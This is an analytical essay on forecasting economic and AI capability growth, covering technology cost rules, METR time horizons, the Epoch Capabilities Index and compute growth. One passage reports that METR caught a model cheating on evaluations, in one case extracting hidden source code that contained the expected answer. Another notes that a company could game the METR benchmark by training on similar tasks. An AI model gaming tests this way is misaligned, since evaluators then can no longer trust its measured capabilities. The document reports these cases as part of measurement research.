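| Productivity growth rises | No | Still no: 1.0% a year in 2019–2025, below 1948–1973 and 1995–2005 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Still yes: labour's share hit a record low in 2026 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Still no: the ratio rose 0.7% a year in 1990–2007, then 0.3%, and fell 0.1% a year in 2019–2025 |
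| Capital goods get cheaper at an ever faster rate | No | Not settled, but the fall in computing costs has slowed |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Yes, slowly | Not settled |
| Consumers spend a growing share on information goods | No | Not settled |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two trends that pointed towards an explosion and concluded that it was about a century away at their current pace.

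The newer figures for capital and output come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Tribune reports that labour received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. But capital's share is a poor test by itself, because it also rises when firms gain the power to charge higher prices.

According to the Bureau's figures, computers and other information-processing equipment contributed 0.5 percentage points to the growth of capital in 2019 and 0.3 in 2024, while software contributed about 0.8 in both years. Information technology does not appear to be coming to dominate the capital stock, but this evidence is partial because the figures measure contributions to growth rather than shares of the stock. The detailed data also end in 2024, so they exclude the latest spending on data centres.

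### Why cheap computing did not speed up the economy

The cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold in the twentieth century without a lasting acceleration in TFP. This is largely because the direct effect of a cheaper input on economic growth is roughly its share of costs multiplied by the rate at which its price falls. If computing makes up 1% of costs and its price falls by 50% a year, it adds about half a percentage point to annual growth. For growth to accelerate, computing has to take a larger share of costs or get cheaper at an increasing rate.

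Information-processing equipment added 0.3 percentage points to capital growth in 2024. Since capital has a weight of about 0.375, that corresponds to only about 0.1 points of output growth, most of which appears under capital rather than TFP.

What happens to the share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers switch to an input when its relative price falls. Suppose that computing starts at 1% of costs and then becomes a trillion times cheaper. The standard formula with a constant elasticity gives very different results:

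| Elasticity | Computing's final share of costs | Total gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | Almost zero | 1% |
| 0.5 | Almost zero | 2% |
| 1 | 1% | 32% |
| 2 | Almost 100% | 10-billion-fold |

At an elasticity below 1, the rest of the economy becomes a bottleneck. A builder who designs a house on a computer still has to wait for permits, deliveries and concrete. If calculation takes 10 of a project's 100 hours, faster computers can save at most 10 hours. The effect is similar when electronics get cheaper and consumers spend the savings on things whose productivity grows slowly, such as health care and education. Nordhaus found that consumers did not shift their spending towards information goods, which suggests that this elasticity is below 1.

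The real economy has done better than the rows for 0 and 0.5 because people kept finding new uses for computers. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, estimate that software and the research behind it supplied half of the 2% annual growth in American labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. They also attribute half of the acceleration since 2012–2017 to software. So hardware's small share of total costs understates information technology's contribution to the economy, though one percentage point of growth a year is far from explosive.

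Bottlenecks may not be permanent. Past estimates of the elasticity come from a period when computers could take over only some kinds of work, and the elasticity would rise if machines could do most of what people now do. Philippon thinks exponential growth in services is almost impossible "short of a true AI revolution".

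## How well extrapolated technology trends have forecast

Jones and colleagues judged two growth laws by how well they forecast a single series, total factor productivity. Nagy and colleagues ran a similar test on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*.

### Six rules for the cost of a product

The 62 technologies include chemicals, computer hardware, energy equipment and a few other products such as beer. Each has 10 to 39 years of data on yearly production and inflation-adjusted cost per unit. For every past year, Nagy and colleagues fitted each rule to the data up to then and forecast the cost in all later years.

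| Rule | What cost depends on | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production (everything made so far) | Best |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current and cumulative production | Worst at long horizons |
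| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Dropped because of large, erratic errors |

Under Moore's rule, which extends Moore's law to any product, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Economists often attribute Wright's rule to learning, since a firm gets more practice as it makes more units. Under Goddard's rule, costs fall because of economies of scale.

The error of a forecast is the gap between the base-10 logarithms of the actual and predicted costs, so an error of 0.3 means that the forecast was off by a factor of two. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the error grows roughly in a straight line:

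√error = a + b × years ahead

For the five remaining rules, a lies between 0.16 and 0.19 and b between 0.024 and 0.028. With values in the middle of those ranges, a typical forecast is off by a factor of 1.2 after five years, 1.5 after ten and 3 after 20.

The ranking of the rules is weak, because Moore's rule is only borderline significantly worse than Wright's, and the differences between technologies are about ten times larger than the differences between rules. A forecaster therefore gains little from choosing the right rule and much more from knowing how erratic the technology has been. Nordhaus's rule is the one that most clearly forecasts worse than the others, even though it fitted past data well. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so a regression can hardly separate their effects, and small changes in the data change the forecast a lot.

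Nagy and colleagues also used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is 4 times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030.

### Why time and production forecast equally well

Let c be the cost of a unit, x cumulative production and t the number of years. The two leading rules are

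Moore: c = c₀·e^(−μt)

Wright: c = c₀·(x/x₀)^(−w)

where μ is the yearly rate at which cost falls. Under Wright's rule, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−w). For solar panels w is about 0.38, so each doubling cuts the cost by 23%.

Now suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially, x = x₀·e^(gt). Then t = ln(x/x₀)/g, and putting this into Moore's rule gives

c = c₀·(x/x₀)^(−μ/g)

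This is Wright's rule with w = μ/g. Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two rules give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at the same rate. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the dataset, and the measured values of w cluster around μ/g.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, explain why this happens even when yearly production is erratic. Cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. If production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as the growth rate of yearly production, so cumulative production looks much like a steady trend over time.

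Lafond and colleagues tested both rules on 51 technologies. Wright's rule did only slightly better than Moore's, even though they gave it the actual production for the years being forecast. A real forecaster would also have to predict production, which could easily erase that small advantage. An earlier study by Alberth (2008) found Wright's rule vastly better. It used different data and measured the forecast horizon in doublings of production instead of years.

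The two rules part company when production growth changes. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the cost of a transistor fell by 50% a year on a logarithmic scale (39% in ordinary terms), cumulative production grew by 58% a year on the same scale, and w was 0.85. The table shows what each rule then predicts for the next ten years if the growth of yearly production halves, stays the same or doubles:

| Growth of production (logarithmic) | Rise in cumulative production | Transistors per dollar, Moore's rule | Transistors per dollar, Wright's rule |
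|---|---|---|---|
| 29% a year | 36-fold | 146-fold | 21-fold |
| 58% a year | 337-fold | 146-fold | 140-fold |
| 116% a year | 57,000-fold | 146-fold | 11,000-fold |

No industry could expand as much as the last row assumes, but the slowdown in the first row has to happen eventually, because production cannot outgrow the economy forever. When production growth slows, Wright's rule predicts slower progress (here an average doubling time of 2.3 years instead of 1.4), while Moore's rule predicts no change. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few such cases to decide between the rules. The near-tie between the rules is therefore a poor guide for an industry whose sales are about to surge or level off.

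Even if Wright's rule clearly forecast costs better than other rules, that would not prove that production causes costs to fall, because lower prices also increase sales, which would produce the same correlation. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee, who found technologies that improved significantly before much production experience had built up.

A forecaster who prefers Wright's rule must also decide whose production to count. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) tests this choice on the parts of a solar installation other than the panels. In forecasts checked against later data, learning was mainly global, and each country's costs depended strongly on costs elsewhere, although many people would expect the costs of these parts to depend on local experience. For equipment that makes hydrogen from water, *The structure of technological learning* shows that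 different reasonable choices about whose production to count lead to materially different cost projections, even with the same learning rate.

### How fast the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wanted a formula for the error that a forecaster could calculate in advance. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) − μ + shock

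The shocks are random, with a standard deviation of K. Their effects are permanent, as in Philippon's revised model of TFP, so the forecast starts from the latest cost instead of the trend line. Farmer and Lafond found that this made forecasts more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

If a forecaster estimates μ from n yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

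K²·(τ + τ²/n)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more in longer forecasts. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. With n = 5, trend error accounts for a sixth of the variance one year ahead and four fifths 20 years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, each using only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that shocks are correlated from year to year, so an unusually good year tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this, θ, which carries part of each year's shock into the next. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors match the real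 ones at nearly all horizons.

They chose θ = 0.63 because it gave that match, so matching the average size of the errors isn't evidence for the formula. Its fit across 20 horizons with that single value is better evidence. But when they estimated θ directly from the cost series, the average was only about 0.25, which is too small to explain the errors. Something besides runs of good and bad years is probably involved. Occasional trend breaks are an obvious candidate, since several of the series have them and the model doesn't include them.

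The choice of technologies also makes the method look better than it would have at the time. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by 13% a year. Someone forecasting early in the record could not have known which technologies to leave out. The remaining technologies are not a random sample, because most of the data come from published studies of falling costs.

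At horizons of up to 11 years, the forecasts showed no significant bias. At longer ones, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than the exponential forecast. If technologies generally followed superexponential curves, progress should have been faster than forecast, and the gap should have grown with time. The evidence is thin because few series are long enough for such forecasts, and most of the technologies are chemicals, not computers. Still, the long-range errors in this wider sample pointed towards slowing, whereas Nagy and colleagues had expected Moore's rule to do worse over long periods because information technology sped up.

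### Transistor costs 5, 10 and 20 years ahead

Farmer and Lafond's record for the transistor covers 38 years, so n is 37. The cost fell by 50% a year on the logarithmic scale, and K is 0.24. Their full formula, with θ = 0.63, gives these forecasts for the number of transistors a dollar buys, relative to the last year of data:

| Years ahead | Middle forecast | 95% range | Average doubling time across the range |
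|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | 2.8- to 53-fold | 0.9 to 3.4 years |
| 10 | 150-fold | 16- to 1,400-fold | 1.0 to 2.5 years |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 630- to 770,000-fold | 1.0 to 2.1 years |

The forecast range for the number of transistors a dollar will buy widens quickly. After five years it runs from about a quarter of the middle forecast to four times it, and after 20 years from 1/35 of the middle forecast to 35 times it. The range for the average doubling time narrows over longer periods, because fast and slow years partly cancel out. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that progress will be rapid over 20 years and still have little idea how many transistors a dollar will buy at the end of them.

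A long record makes the forecast range much narrower. If the record had only nine yearly changes, the span of the comparison of Nvidia's P100 and GB300 above, the same trend and volatility would give a 20-year range from less than 1/150 of the central forecast to more than 150 times it. AI chips may well also be more volatile than transistors were. Across the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster also had larger shocks.

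These ranges are reliable only if the trend continues. Applied in 2012, the formula would have given odds of about 40 to 1 that a dollar would buy at least 16 times as many transistors by 2022. In Milind Shah's figures, but not Intel's, transistor costs stopped falling around 2012. If Shah's figures are right, a dollar bought about the same number of transistors in 2022 as in 2012. The formula could not have predicted this because it does not allow for trend breaks. Physical limits and the rising cost of factories were better clues, but neither appears in a series of past prices.

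### Extrapolation and expert judgement

Extrapolation may still be better than the alternatives even if it is often off by a factor of three. Meng, Way and colleagues compared it with surveys of experts for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They used Wright's and Moore's rules to make forecasts from several past years, then compared these forecasts and the experts' estimates with actual costs in 2019. The actual cost fell within the extrapolated range more often than within the experts' range, and the middle extrapolation was also closer to the actual cost.

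Overconfidence seems to be part of the experts' problem. Meng and colleagues found that experts' forecasts for 2030 generally had narrower ranges than those from the two rules. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports the same weakness in reviews of older forecasts, where actual values too often fell outside the experts' ranges.

But extrapolation did not do well in absolute terms. Both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies, probably because government support and changing markets transformed the energy sector. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of Meng's co-authors, warns in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers only one period and a group of technologies whose costs are correlated. Because the six technologies benefited from the same policies,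 they provide far fewer than six independent tests.

According to Altiorem's *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, a summary of research by Rupert Way and others, widely used energy models assumed that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020. They actually fell by about 15% a year, so by 2020 the models' cost estimates were nearly four times too high. Extrapolating the decline in solar panel prices since 1980, about 10% a year, would also have overestimated costs, but by a factor of about 1.8.

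Expert forecasts can be too optimistic as well as too cautious. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Looking at past trends would have helped forecasters of both solar and nuclear power, because solar costs had been falling quickly and nuclear costs had been rising.

A new technology has no trend to extrapolate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues developed in 2024 for such cases. They ask experts how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted for each customer, then take a learning rate from existing technologies with similar answers. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. This is encouraging only if the ranges were reasonably narrow, since very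 wide ranges would overlap too.

### Exponential, S-shaped or superexponential

The forecasting tests so far compare rules that all give an exponential trend when production grows steadily. They do not test an exponential against an S-curve or a hyperbola, the comparison that matters most for claims of acceleration.

Recent work has compared growth curves mainly by how well they fit past data. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) fitted several curves to the history of AI development, including an exponential, a single S-curve, a sequence of S-curves like the one Kurzweil describes, and a curve that oscillates as it approaches a finite-time singularity. The sequence of S-curves fitted best, and the single S-curve fitted better than the exponential. The paper takes this as strong evidence against continued exponential growth, but fit alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion.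 A sequence of S-curves can follow almost any past series, but forecasting with it requires knowing when the next S-curve will begin and how high it will rise. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) also favors an S-shaped model based on fit, in its case for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tests a different kind of forecast, the chance that the best available product in a category will improve in a given year. It checks 2,393 predictions from 2005 to 2023. A model that used four facts about the past record did better in most years than one that also used twenty indicators of the products on the market. The larger model was overconfident when it predicted a high chance of improvement. Nordhaus's rule failed in much the same way, though it added only one variable.

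## Whether AI capability measures are accelerating

Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of data on transistor prices. Direct measures of what AI systems can do go back only about seven years. The two best known, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, both sped up in 2024. It is much harder to tell whether they have kept speeding up since, partly because METR's tasks are now too easy for the best models.

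### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI systems self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer can score. It rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays specialists with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

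P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

Kwa and colleagues (2025), at METR, introduced this measure and found that 80% horizons are about five times shorter than 50% horizons. This implies a β of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would then have an 80% horizon of one hour and, if the curve still held at 99%, a 99% horizon of a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

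A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An AI with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily do every two-hour job. METR times specialists who start without background knowledge, like new employees, so someone familiar with the project might need much less time. When GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third.

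### Doubling times

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-tested 14 models on a larger set of tasks, with 228 instead of 170:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
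| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The first row uses the old estimates for models from before 2023 in both columns.)

If the horizon had grown at a constant rate, the rows would be roughly equal. But changing the tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, because the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

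In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and the leading horizon had doubled about six times since GPT-4o in May 2024, so the correction would lengthen the doubling time over that period by only about 5%.

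The human times are a bigger source of error, but they mostly affect the level of the horizon rather than the doubling time. METR treats them as exact and ignores failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied these assumptions and found that doubling times always changed by less than 10%. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

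The doubling time is robust to an error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor, because such an error moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more capable people. If METR did, the human times for those tasks are too short, and the horizon has grown faster than METR estimates.

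### One break or continued acceleration

The doubling times in the table shrink with each later window, but this doesn't show continuous acceleration. A single speed-up in 2024 would produce the same pattern, because each later window contains less of the slow period. The last window also starts from a low point. METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version, so the leading model had hardly improved in eight months.

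Periods that don't overlap are a better test. These doubling times come from METR's figures for individual models on the new tasks:

| Period | Horizon at start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.5 to 5 minutes | Over 2 years |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 5 to 60 minutes | 2.6 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 60 to 320 minutes | 3.7 months |
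| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | 320 to at least 960 minutes | Under 3 months |

The third row fits a hyperbola poorly, because on a hyperbola the doubling time would have kept shrinking. The last row could mark a new acceleration, but it rests on one model at the limit of what METR can measure. The errors are also large, with METR's interval for Opus 4.5 running from 170 to 729 minutes.

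METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential clearly fit best. This is weak evidence about growth since then, because most of the data came from before the speed-up. METR also rejects S-shaped curves because it sees no sign of slowing, and without such a sign, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The same problem affects the S-shaped fit in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, mentioned in the previous section.

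Epoch AI compared how well seven curves fit four measures of capability, including METR's time horizon. The curves were a straight line, a line with at most one break, four curves that bend upwards, and separate lines for non-reasoning models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the time horizon means exponential growth, and any of the four bending curves means superexponential growth. Three of the four measures showed acceleration. The separate lines fitted best, but other curves with acceleration also did well. Nagy and colleagues had similar difficulty choosing between their two-piece exponential and their hyperbola.

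Forecasters disagree about whether growth in AI time horizons will speed up or slow down. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew threefold a year before 2024 and have grown tenfold a year since. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, writes that many people instead expect growth to become superexponential, because an AI that can plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks has most of the skills it needs to work for several months.

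Todd's argument is plausible, but testing it takes time. Consider a scenario in which the horizon's growth rate starts at its 2024–2025 pace and rises by a fifth each year. By the same reasoning as for TFP, the horizon would differ from an exponential by twice the measurement error for a model like Opus 4.5 after about a year and a half, or after about four years if the analyst also has to estimate the initial growth rate. However, METR ran out of tasks long enough to measure the horizon after roughly two years of fast growth.

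### The tasks run out

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The new task set has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. When a model solves nearly everything, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is at or beyond the longest tasks, so a few failures determine the result. METR (2026) had already called the set nearly saturated in its February progress report.

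The previous task set had a similar weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the set's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range the leading models crossed during 2025. A company that trained its models on similar tasks could therefore have raised their scores a lot without improving them as much on other work.

Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty in these estimates. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

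*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a capability update that METR's researchers published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. A single trend break predicts exponential growth after 2024.

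### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends less on any one set of tasks, because it combines many benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions together. The standard formula is

P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−a(C − D))]

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Models and benchmarks share one scale, so Epoch AI can score a model that has taken only some of the tests and can add harder benchmarks as models improve.

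Epoch AI finds that the best score on its AI capability index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It also reports that the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two versions are not strictly comparable, so the difference is at most weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

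Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the break, but OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, five months after the estimated date. Either the estimate is imprecise or something else contributed. The improvement of 6 points a year among non-reasoning models is also a poor guide to how fast models would have improved without the new method, because the leading laboratories moved much of their effort to reasoning models.

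The size of the break is also uncertain. Epoch AI finds that METR's horizon grew 40% faster after October 2024. METR's own estimates of the doubling time fall from 196 to 89 days, which means growth more than twice as fast, but the periods they cover overlap.

The ECI, like a chess rating, has no natural unit, so a straight line on it does not show that capability grows linearly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports that about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models that METR tested. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, so the same progress is linear in one measure and exponential in the other. A sudden change of slope, like the one in 2024, should appear in both.

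In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. The newest models were also above the earlier trend on the institute's own cyber tasks. This is evidence of faster progress in hacking specifically, where a computer can easily check success.

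### A second speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports signs of another acceleration, which four METR researchers found during 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's own version of the ECI, based mostly on internal benchmarks, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

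The earlier period mostly falls after the 2024 break, so this would be a second speed-up. It is also the hardest result for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

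The result also depends on which models the chart includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that the public models alone could show a one-off jump at Claude Mythos with no later change in the growth rate. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and including them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. Growth still accelerates under that fit, but part of the 1.9 comes from a jump that may not recur.

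METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with its competitors, which would not speed up the frontier as a whole. Earlier in 2026, Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and autonomous work than Epoch AI's, whose top end depends more on mathematics. If so, both indices could be right, because coding could be speeding up while other skills improve steadily.

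### Tasks from real research

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, though with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends, but the time horizons differed widely between areas. These results also come from benchmarks rather than everyday work. Figures on how well AI agents do the work researchers actually give them became available only in September 2026, with OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

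Naam inferred from those figures that the 80% horizon stayed flat between January and July. After OpenAI updated them in November, he estimated the horizon at 16 minutes, and at 9 minutes from similar Google data. He estimates that extrapolating METR's benchmark through the ECI gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. A constant gap of that size would be only five doublings, or about 20 months at the benchmark's pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts, so the gap is widening.

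OpenAI's November report gives a different impression, with success rates on long tasks rising quickly. METR's logistic curve helps to reconcile the two. The last two rows of this table apply it to OpenAI's success rates, placing the tasks at the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
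| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the benchmark's pace, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents succeeded much more often at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. The 80% figures are rough because they extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it. Still, they suggest that OpenAI and Naam are describing the same data at different levels of reliability. On METR's own tasks, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

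Changes in the mix of tasks could hide progress, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers delegated more of this coding, the average success rate would understate the agents' improvement, and could even fall while they got better at both tasks.

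### How strong is the case for acceleration?

The best argument that AI is still accelerating is that people who follow these measures closely have recently underestimated progress. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering in 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected the trends to slow down if anything. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of the acceleration that followed at about 4%. These missed forecasts, together with Anthropic's index and the British cyber tests, make a second speed-up in late 2025 or early 2026 quite plausible.

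However, the measures are far from independent. They test many of the same models, mostly on problems with answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on those problems, so one change in training could have made all the measures rise faster in 2024 without starting a lasting acceleration. Since then, the ECI, the broadest public measure, has risen in a nearly straight line. Forecasters who rely on public data have good reason to assume that the faster pace since 2024 will continue for now, but not that the doubling time will keep shrinking.

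## What slower hardware progress would mean for AI capability

Measures of AI capability sped up in 2024, when the performance per dollar of AI chips was hardly rising. The two can move apart because a training run depends on more than the price of chips:

effective compute = spending × performance per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two factors multiply to give training compute, the number of operations in the training run. Doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute, because it halves the compute a developer needs for a given result. Chip progress affects only the second factor, which has probably grown more slowly than the other two.

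### How much of the growth came from money

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar by 49%. These figures fit together:

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

About three quarters of the growth came from spending more. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total, and the logarithm of 3.5 is 76% of the logarithm of 5.2.

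Some of that money paid for longer runs. Epoch AI spreads the cost of a computing cluster over the time a run uses it, so a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs twice as much. Runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which leaves a factor of 2.5 for spending on more hardware at once:

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on hardware at any one time | 2.5 | about 55% |
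| Longer runs | 1.4 | about 20% |
| Better performance per dollar | 1.49 | about 25% |

Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Faster chips also cost more, so some of the growth attributed to chip speed came from developers spending more.

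Spending's share of the growth in training compute is uncertain because in another Epoch AI series, which starts in 2016, training costs rise only 2.4-fold a year. If compute grew fivefold a year, spending would then account for 54% of the growth, and everything else would have to contribute a factor of 2.1 a year, far more than 49%. Shorter number formats could explain part of that gap, since training compute counts only operations, while the 49% figure also counts bits.

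Since 2020, training compute has grown about 10,000-fold. If budgets had stayed constant, chip improvements of 49% a year would have increased it about tenfold.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more than estimates of chip progress. Most of those in this table come from a collection by Cunningham and colleagues. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

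| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold |
| Time to train a model to GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Pretraining, one average for all sizes | 3-fold |
| All training methods, judged by METR's time horizon | 3.5-fold |
| Language models, a compromise between training and running costs | 4-fold |
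| All training methods, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of development. Those for pretraining leave out reinforcement learning and other later stages. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the source of the fourfold figure, reports that a single improvement in these later stages often raises performance in a particular area as much as using more than five times the compute, and occasionally about 100 times.

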